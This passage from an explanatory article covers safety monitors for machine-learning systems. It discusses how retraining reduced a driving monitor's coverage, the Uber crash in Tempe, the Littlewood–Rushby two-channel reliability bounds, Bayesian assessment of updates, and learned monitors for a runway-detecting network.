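The result is consistent with the proof for the rover's switch. If that proof's assumptions hold, coverage is 100 per cent, so the crash rate is zero however many hazards the controller creates.

Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had no such guarantee. Nobody had worked out the states from which braking would always be enough, which is much harder in moving traffic than among the rover's fixed obstacles. The monitor's coverage never exceeded 76 per cent, so it always missed some hazards, and how many it missed depended on the controller.

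The distinction also affects how developers should retrain. Phan and colleagues penalised the rover's controller for every command that would have triggered the switch. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would worsen the loss of coverage. For a partial monitor it probably would, because the penalties would teach the controller to avoid only the hazards that the monitor detects.

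A real Simplex system could have the same problem if its assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, the rover's sensors could miss a chair leg between two beams. If retraining made the controller drive closer to chair legs, the rover would encounter more hazards that the switch can't detect, and the number of interventions would not show the increase.

### How far the experiment reaches

Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, and say their numbers do not apply to real cars. The controller was immature. Even at stage 5, in the lightest traffic, it would have crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. They chose such a poor driver to produce plenty of crashes to count. A mature controller has far fewer hazards left to remove, so the monitor's coverage might change less with each update, or might depend almost entirely on a few rare hazards.

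All five versions also came from one training run, so the results do not show how often training would weaken a monitor. Repeating the training many times would answer that, and the researchers propose it as future work. They also suggest simulating crashes that the monitor causes and measuring how severe each one is.

Coverage also fell between stages 2 and 5 in an earlier run of the experiment, but by about half as much. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2021), a set of workshop slides with the same title as the later paper, reports coverage of 75 per cent at stage 1, 82 per cent at stage 2 and 74 per cent at stage 5. The size of the fall therefore seems to depend on the details of the experiment, which is another reason to treat 39 per cent as an example rather than an estimate for other systems.

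### The crash in Tempe

The replay method left out crashes caused by unnecessary braking. Uber's self-driving division was worried about this kind of braking when it designed the software for its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the probable cause as the inattention of the human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

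The car was a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with automatic emergency braking. Uber's modifications switched this off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system to follow if both commanded braking.

Uber's software could also brake, but it held back the brakes for one second if preventing a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or would require the braking to build up by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During this delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within those limits still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the software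 sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Uber's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 2.5 s | Volvo's system would have warned the driver, according to Volvo's simulation |
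| 1.4 s | Volvo's system would have started braking, according to the same simulation |
| 1.2 s | Uber's software recognises an emergency and begins the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach their limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The car would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph when it hit her.

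Uber's software lost far more time before the delay began, when it had detected an object but for 4.4 seconds did not recognise that a collision was coming. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was heading. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The emergency braking relied on the same perception software as the normal driving, so a perception error affected both. Volvo's system, like the lidar monitor in the simulation, had separate sensors and software.

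Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. All 20 runs are versions of the same event, so they don't show that the system's coverage is 85 per cent. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car had approached at about 44 mph, slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

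However, some independent evidence supports this. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions.

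### A human monitor can get worse too

With Volvo's braking off and Uber's restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times. The final glance lasted about five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

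Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures in automated systems that seldom fail. A human monitor's coverage can therefore fall as the controller improves, even if the remaining hazards are no harder to detect. Only the hazards changed in the simulation, whereas a person who watches a reliable system for months may also pay less attention. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, removing a second person who might have noticed a failure.

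Uber's concern about false alarms had some basis. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many followed unnecessary braking.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber reported that false alarms did not increase. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so this result does not show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at the speed of the crash.

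## What evidence a simple, fixed monitor needs

The number of crashes that the monitor in the driving simulation missed depended on the controller. A monitor that caught every hazard would work equally well with any controller. Engineers can never be certain that they have built such a monitor, but if it is simple enough, they may be able to show that it very probably catches every hazard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much safety such a claim can support.

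The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so a claim that its design contains no faults is at least conceivable.

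### Why the two failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose each of two systems fails on one demand in 1,000. The chance that both fail on the same demand is the product of these figures, one in a million, only if their failures are independent. Some demands are harder than others for any system, so independence can't be assumed.

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, perhaps because the sensor readings conflict. Each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others, so each fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ of all demands. Both fail on

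0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of all demands, which is a hundred times the naive figure. This can happen even if the two development teams never met. In general, the probability that both fail is

p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each system fails on a particular kind of demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both, and developers seldom know its size. Littlewood and Rushby still consider a second system worthwhile, and cite experiments in which the average benefit was considerable. The difficulty is in calculating the benefit for one particular pair.

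### The two-channel bound

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using a different kind of probability for the simpler system. They call it perfect if it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the controller fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the monitor is not perfect. The bound then takes three steps:

1. The whole system can fail only if the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor would catch the failure.
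2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, namely that it fails every time the controller does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect.
3. An imperfection is a permanent fact about the monitor's design. It does not make the current demand any harder, so the controller's chance of failing is still p_A.

Therefore

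P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

A finished monitor either has a fault or doesn't, so to interpret a 1 per cent chance of imperfection, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process could have produced for the same problem. One in a hundred would be imperfect. The figure of 10⁻⁵ is therefore an average over these possible programs. In 99 cases out of 100 the monitor catches everything, and in the remaining case the system could fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. An airline can't spread this risk by buying more aircraft, because they would all carry the same monitor.

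For a controller that drives continuously, the same argument works with failures per hour. If the controller breaks the safety property once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, not counting failures that affect both.

Retraining the controller changes p_A, so developers have to estimate it again. But p_B can stay the same if the argument for the monitor's perfection holds for every controller, as the proof for the rover's switch did. The bound is of no use for the lidar monitor in the driving simulation. That monitor missed some hazards, so its p_B was 1 and the product is the controller's own failure rate.

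Aircraft guidelines already allow a more rigorously assured monitor to compensate for a less rigorously assured controller. Littlewood and Rushby cite an example in which a level C controller and a level A monitor together meet level A.

### When an assessor doubts both

Assessors don't know p_A or p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor is unsure whether the developers understood the requirements. If they did, the assessor puts p_A at 0.0002 and p_B at 0.002. If they didn't, the figures are 0.0018 and 0.018. With both cases equally likely, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of the products is

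½ × (0.0002 × 0.002 + 0.0018 × 0.018) = 1.64 × 10⁻⁵

This is 64 per cent higher than the product of the averages, because the bad values occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link can come only from something the two systems share, such as a misunderstood requirement or a common part. They set aside a probability C for these shared problems and assume that the system then fails every time:

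P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. Adding it doubles the earlier result to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and better evidence about the controller and monitor soon makes little difference to the total. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

They also report a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that does not assume the doubts are independent. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule's weakness is that it gives no information about the remaining 15 per cent.

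For aircraft monitors, Littlewood and Rushby think C can be replaced with a smaller term, the rate of failures in mechanisms the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. The monitor checks a safety property instead of the controller's detailed requirements, so a mistake in those requirements need not affect both. Good design can reduce the rate of shared failures, but this is harder when the controller and monitor both have to interpret a street scene. The perception error in Tempe would have counted toward this rate, and a proof about Uber's braking code would not have reduced it.

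Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that assumptions that are cautious at first can become optimistic once test results come in. The second step above assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does. If the monitor catches even one controller failure in a test, this assumption implies that the monitor is perfect, because an imperfect one would have failed too. Assessors can therefore use the assumption for a first estimate, but they need a more detailed model to learn from the failures that the monitor catches.

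### Needless interventions

The bound covers only hazards that the monitor misses. A monitor that kept the factory cart's brakes on permanently would be perfect in this sense, though the cart would never deliver anything. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess needless interventions separately, with their own probability of imperfection. Leaving out the shared mechanisms, their rate is at most

(rate of needless interventions if the monitor is imperfect) × (probability that it is imperfect in this respect)

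This formula does not include the controller's reliability because an imperfect monitor can intervene needlessly at any moment of normal operation, whereas a missed hazard matters only when the controller also fails. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a needless intervention is dangerous, the monitor may need a probability of imperfection as low as one in a million. If testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would intervene needlessly at a rate of only about one in 1,000, a similar probability of imperfection may be enough.

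A monitor's intervention can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor was checking the data from one of the electronic buses, which carry information between instruments, and its designers had classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft exceeded that rate, so the monitor registered a bus fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

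### Meeting the specification is not the same as covering the hazard

The monitor on Flight 903 did what its specification required. A proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded, and the displays would still have gone blank. The mistake was in the specification, which treated an implausible roll rate as a sign of a faulty bus.

The opposite error occurred on 8 February 2005, when an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever was healthier, but the one it selected could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers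 wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. A claim about distribution would appear in the aircraft's assurance case anyway, and an alarm based on it could have sounded much earlier in the flight. In general, they recommend taking monitored properties from the assurance case, because critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and the faults are often in the requirements.

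They do not fold this problem into the probability of perfection. A property may match the real hazard well in some situations and badly in others, so assessors have to measure how often it matches. One way to include the result is to let m be the share of the controller's failures that the monitored property does not cover. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × (m + p_B)

If the property misses 5 per cent of the failures and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound becomes 10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.01) = 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the original. Even a flawless proof of the code would reduce it only to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Retraining the controller can also change the share of failures that the property misses (m), which is how a fixed monitor lost coverage in the driving simulation.

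### The evidence for probable perfection

Several kinds of evidence are needed because each leaves different mistakes undetected. For the factory cart's monitor, the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor checks the right property | A short formal specification, derived from the assurance case and reviewed by people who did not write it | A hazard that nobody thought of |
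| The program meets the specification | A machine-checked proof, or a program generated from the specification | A fault in the proof tool or the compiler |
| The program runs without crashing and finishes on time | Analysis of the code for errors such as overflow, and of its longest possible running time | Other software that blocks the processor or overwrites memory |
| A fault in the controller does not disable the monitor | Separate sensors, software and power | Conditions that affect both sets of sensors, such as dust |
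| The monitor still works when parts break | Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults and record the response | Faults that nobody injected |

The specification has to be short because people must judge whether it is right, and no tool can do this for them. They can easily review a rule such as "Brake if the measured distance is below 10 m", but a learned monitor has no such rule.

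Timing needs its own evidence because a proof about a program's output may not show when the output arrives. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) extends the two-channel argument to systems that have to meet deadlines. Fault injection tests the connections between parts that engineers may have analysed separately. NASA, for example, simulated a hardover at every half-second of the F-15's planned manoeuvres.

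Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a well-verified monitor, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues still called how best to learn this probability an open question. The 1 per cent in the example is therefore a judgement that an assessor has to defend, and it rests on much less data than a failure rate measured in tests.

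If testing for approval reveals a single safety-critical failure, the claim that the monitor is perfect is false, and Littlewood and Rushby say the monitor must be replaced entirely. Developers cannot repair the fault and keep the old claim.

Strigini and Wright, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, argue that showing a monitor is probably perfect, meaning that it will never fail, is useful for systems that must go a whole lifetime without failing. A monitor that fails on average once in 100,000 demands has only a 37 per cent chance of handling 100,000 demands without a failure. If a monitor is 99 per cent likely to be perfect, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however many demands it faces.

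### How much testing would replace the proof?

If a system fails on a share p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure probability is below p, testers need enough failure-free demands to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

About 3,000 failure-free demands are needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 10⁻⁵. For 99 per cent confidence, the level that Littlewood, Salako and colleagues use, the number is about 4.6/p, where p is the bound on the failure probability. If the monitor fails once during the tests, the number needed for 95 per cent confidence in 10⁻³ rises to about 4,700.

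The saving from a probably perfect monitor is now easy to see. Testing the controller and monitor as a single unit would take 300,000 demands to support 10⁻⁵. With the bound, 3,000 demands on the controller could support p_A, and the proof and other analysis could supply the remaining factor of 100. (The 3,000 tests leave 5 per cent doubt about the controller's figure, which the assessor still has to account for.)

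Each hazard is one demand on the monitor, so hours of uneventful driving do not count as tests. If the cart's controller creates one hazard every 100 hours, 3,000 hazards would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous driving for a single cart. Testers would have to create hazards deliberately or simulate them, in the same mix that occurs in service. They would also need a reliable way to tell whether the monitor responded correctly. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴.

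Road vehicles need much lower rates. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND research institute that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than about one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years to cover that distance.

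The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand approaches to the same shelf on one afternoon would provide far less evidence than three thousand independent approaches. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about this assumption and check whether the doubts matter.

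### What a change does to past evidence

All this testing estimates the failure probability of one system in one environment. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that standard statistical methods therefore treat any change as invalidating the earlier results. This is often too strict. If a system has worked for ten years and engineers repair one known weakness, those ten years should still be some evidence that the repaired system is reliable.

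In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results arrive. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience can make the result too favourable. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. Its result is the worst that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

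Littlewood, Salako and colleagues applied this method to a system that replaces an older one. In the examples below, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Each figure is the new system's worst-case average failure probability.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | No belief that the old system is perfect | Old system 50% likely to be perfect | Old system 95% likely to be perfect |
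|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 | 0.000061 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 | 0.0000061 |

Before any tests, the worst-case figure is about 0.11 in all three columns, because the method assumes that the new system always fails in the cases the assessor doubts. A few tests make this very unlikely, but in the first column the figure stops improving at one in 1,000. This is because the assessor's beliefs never rule out the possibility that the old system was only just within its limit and the new one is exactly as good. If there is a credible chance that the old system was perfect, the figure can improve further. A strong case for the first version of a monitor can therefore make its replacement easier to assess.

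Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better should not simply reuse the old system's distribution as the prior. In one example, the old system's average failure probability is one in 1,000. After 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system, reusing the old distribution gives an average failure probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, while the conservative method gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the old system was very bad, a better one might still be mediocre, and mediocre systems pass tests more often than very bad ones. The tests therefore reduce doubt about the new system by less than the reused distribution implies.

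Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss an even stranger result from earlier work. As the old system accumulated failure-free operation, confidence in the new one rose at first and then fell. The assessor believed that the new system was probably better than the old one, but didn't assume this would still be true if the old one were very good. After enough failure-free operation, the remaining worst case was that the old system was excellent and its replacement inadequate.

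The problem disappears if the improvement is "unconditional", meaning that the new system is no worse with probability φ whatever the old system's true failure rate. One of their examples is adding an independent safety monitor, since the combined system should then miss only hazards that the old one also missed. After a very long failure-free record for the old system and n failure-free tests of the new one, the worst-case confidence that the new system meets a required limit r is

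φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

where ε is a stricter limit that the assessor already has some confidence in. With φ at 90 per cent, r at 10⁻³ and ε at 10⁻⁴, 1,000 tests raise confidence from 90 to 96 per cent. Without the old record, 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 tests, although the two kinds of confidence are not strictly the same.

The mathematics also applies when a system stays the same and moves to an environment that seems no harder. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues give the example of the inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 in the mistaken belief that the new conditions were no more demanding. The calculation takes such a belief as an input and cannot test it, so somebody still has to check it.

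Developers can also limit the harm if they are wrong about a system's safety. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new system on a small scale and expanding its use as safe operation accumulates. Strigini (2025) recommends adding a weaker backup claim in case the main one is false. For example, if a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, and would miss at most one hazard in 1,000 if it were, its expected miss rate is at most one in 100,000.

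### A monitor that changes

A claim of perfection belongs to one design, so each new version of a monitor needs its own.

As an illustration, suppose a monitor goes through 50 updates, and each updated version has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all 50 versions were perfect is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one imperfect version went into service. To keep the chance that all were perfect at 99 per cent, the doubt about each version would have to be about one in 5,000, which is near the most ambitious end of Littlewood and Rushby's range.

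The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The chance that all 50 versions were perfect would be 99 per cent if all the doubt concerned one shared cause, such as a fault in the proof tool that would affect every version, but only 50 per cent if at most one version could be imperfect. Shared doubt weakened the case for a controller and monitor, but it helps here because the 50 versions then carry only one risk.

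Updates weaken the claim that the monitor will never fail during the system's life, but they do not by themselves make the system more dangerous from hour to hour. Only one version runs at a time, and with a 1 per cent doubt about that version and a controller that fails once in 1,000 demands, the bound is still 10⁻⁵. Updates also leave less time to build up test evidence for each version. If every version needed 3,000 failure-free demands, 50 versions would need 150,000.

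Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce that number when an update is clearly an improvement. Raising the cart's threshold from 10 m to 12 m makes it brake earlier, so the new version should catch every hazard the old one caught, provided that early braking does no harm. Estimating its rate of needless stops still requires new evidence. Lowering the threshold makes the cart brake later, so the old record gives little support for the most important claim, that the monitor catches hazards.

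Confidence in improvement also falls over a series of updates. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that each update is no worse than the last, and these judgements are independent, the chance that none of ten updates was worse than the one before is only 35 per cent. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues analysed a single replacement and left longer sequences of versions to future work.

Engineers could prove once that no permitted update can break the safety property, instead of making a new claim for every version. For the cart, the update rule might allow any threshold of 10 m or more. One claim would then cover all 50 versions, as long as the braking rate and top speed used to calculate the 10 m remained correct.

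## Learned monitors for a landing camera

A claim that a monitor is probably perfect starts from a short rule that people can review, and nobody has such a rule for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on such a network in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the network misread and more than a third of those it read correctly.

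The network is part of a landing system that calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. The network draws a box around the runway. To compare this box with the true one, the researchers divided the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover, and counted any result below 0.7 as a misreading. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which is just below the threshold.

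Developers usually train the monitor on examples, like the network, because it is hard to write a rule that detects misread images. The factory cart's rule compares a measured distance with a limit. A rule for misread images would have to compare the network's box with the runway's true position, which the network is itself meant to find. A rule about the network's internal values would be hard to review, because nobody can say what a value of 3.4 in one of them means for safety. If another instrument gave the aircraft's position precisely enough, a monitor could calculate where the runway should appear, but then the aircraft would have little need for the camera.

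### What each monitor observes

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the kind of problem they look for.

| Monitor | What it observes | What it assumes | Version in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions monitor | Position, attitude and other sensor data | The network works in the conditions it was designed for | Limits on six measures of position and attitude |
| Input monitor | The image, before the network processes it | The network works on images like those in its training data | Normal ranges for four properties of the image |
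| Network monitor | The network's internal values or its output | Errors leave a recognisable trace in those values | Recorded ranges of values from the layer before the output |

Researchers call the three approaches operational design domain, out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitoring. Many published "out-of-distribution" detectors read the network's internal values, and Dario and colleagues count these detectors as network monitors. An odd internal value may mean that the image is unusual, or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary one.

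The conditions monitor does have a written rule. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side, rolled by no more than 10 degrees, and within three similar limits. Engineers can verify such a rule, but an aircraft inside the limits can still get a wrong box. The design conditions also included clear daylight, which the monitor could not check because the dataset has no weather information.

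For the input monitor, the team measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges in every training image. They fitted a curve to the values of each property and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four properties falls in the extremes.

Some network monitors reject outputs with a low confidence score, and others compare several networks and reject an image when the networks disagree. A third type looks for inconsistencies over time, such as a runway that disappears in one frame and returns in the next. Designers can write this third type by hand, but it misses mistakes that the network repeats in every frame.

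### Distances and recorded ranges

A neural network converts an image into successive lists of numbers, called activations or features. Similar lists tend to produce similar outputs, so a monitor can compare the list for a new image with lists it recorded from the training images. As a simple example, suppose the list has only two numbers, A and B. On training images, A averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and B averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

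One family of monitors measures how far a new image is from the training data:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record A and B for each.
2. Calculate the average and the spread of each number.
3. For a new image, measure how far each number is from its average, in standard deviations, and combine the results.
4. Reject the image if the combined distance exceeds a threshold.

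If A and B vary independently, the distance is

D = √[ ((A − 5) / 1)² + ((B − 2) / 0.5)² ]

For an image with A = 6 and B = 3.5, this gives √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. If the threshold is 3, the monitor rejects the image. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for numbers that rise and fall together. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training images instead of to the average, which works better when the training data form several separate groups.

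The landing experiment used the simpler method of recorded ranges. During training, the monitor stores the lowest and highest values of each number, say 2.5 to 7.5 for A and 0.8 to 3.4 for B. In operation, it rejects any image in which a number falls outside its recorded range. The image with B = 3.5 fails this test too.

Together, the ranges form a box, which can have corners that contain no training images. An image with A = 7.4 and B = 3.3 passes, even if no training image had such high values of both at once. Its distance from the average is √(2.4² + 2.6²), or about 3.5, so the first method would reject it. Designers can shrink the empty corners by sorting the training values into groups and giving each group its own box. They can also widen the ranges to reduce false alarms. Extending B's range by a tenth of its width at each end raises its upper limit to 3.66, so the monitor accepts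 the image with B = 3.5.

Dario and colleagues recorded values only from images that the network had read correctly, so their boxes show the range of values it produced when it was right. Retraining the network changes its internal values, so developers have to record new ranges. Neither method can detect a mistake in which the network converts a taxiway into the numbers it normally produces for a runway.

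### An unfamiliar image is not always a misread one

Suppose the landing network processes 1,000 images, of which 100 are unlike anything in its training data:

| | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 810 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar images | 60 | 40 |

The network might misread a familiar image because a taxiway runs alongside the runway, or correctly read an image in unfamiliar evening light because the runway markings still stand out. A flawless out-of-distribution detector rejects exactly the 100 unfamiliar images. This prevents 40 of the 130 misreadings, or 31 per cent, but also discards 60 correct readings. The detector misses the other 90 misreadings because they occur on familiar images.

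Dario and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Guérin and colleagues, and they score all three monitors on detecting the network's errors. A monitor therefore raises a false alarm if it rejects an unfamiliar image for which the network's output was correct.

### How the three monitors performed

Only 7,868 of the dataset's 12,212 training images met the limits on position and attitude, so the team discarded the rest. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and it misread 20.2 per cent of them. (The team also reports that it found 78.1 per cent of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies at least 21.9 per cent were misread, so the two figures do not quite agree.)

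The percentages below follow from the team's results. A monitor that rejected images at random would score the same in both columns.

| Monitor | Misread images rejected | Correctly read images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 20% | 19% |
| Network | 20% | 8% |
| Conditions and input | 37% | 34% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Only the network monitor was clearly better than random. The differences for the other two are small enough to be due to chance. Dario and colleagues observe that the monitors' benefits nearly add up when they work together, and conclude that they complement each other. But this is weak evidence that the conditions and input monitors find different errors, because random monitors with the same rejection rates would together have rejected about 36 per cent of the misread images, almost the same as the actual 37 per cent.

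The images that pass the monitors matter most to the rest of the landing system. With all three monitors in place, the network misread about 18 per cent of the accepted images, compared with 20 per cent of all images without a monitor. The monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images to achieve that improvement.

The input monitor is meant for abnormal images, so the team tested it separately on test images altered with five kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity. Four of the 15 combinations show how differently the monitors behaved.

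| Corruption | Images the network misread | Input monitor: misread rejected | Input monitor: correct rejected | Network monitor: misread rejected | Network monitor: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Brightness, severe | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

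Under noise and severe brightness, the input monitor shut the system down. That is sensible when the network is wrong 82 per cent of the time, but under mild noise the network was still right about 68 per cent of the time. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable because these corruptions are rare. Medium frosted blur is more worrying because the network's error rate nearly doubled, yet the input monitor still rejected about a fifth of the images. The blur apparently left the four image properties within their normal ranges.

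The network monitor did badly under severe noise, rejecting 46 per cent of the correct readings and only 6 per cent of the wrong ones. This may be because it checks the values behind each box the network draws, so it may have nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

### The 2021 benchmark and later results

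Results for learned monitors had looked even worse five years earlier. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets they built from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects. Some datasets contained objects that the network had never seen, and others contained noise, simulated weather, sensor failures or small changes designed to mislead the network. One monitor rejected images that it reconstructed poorly, one used recorded ranges, and one used an adjusted confidence score.

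Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). On objects the network had never seen, the best score was 0.23. Across the benchmark, they concluded that the monitors were about as accurate as random ones, although individual results varied widely. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 in heavy fog, where it rejected 93 per cent of the ordinary images. Adding a monitor also lowered the network's score on ordinary traffic signs, from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors cancelled so many correct answers.

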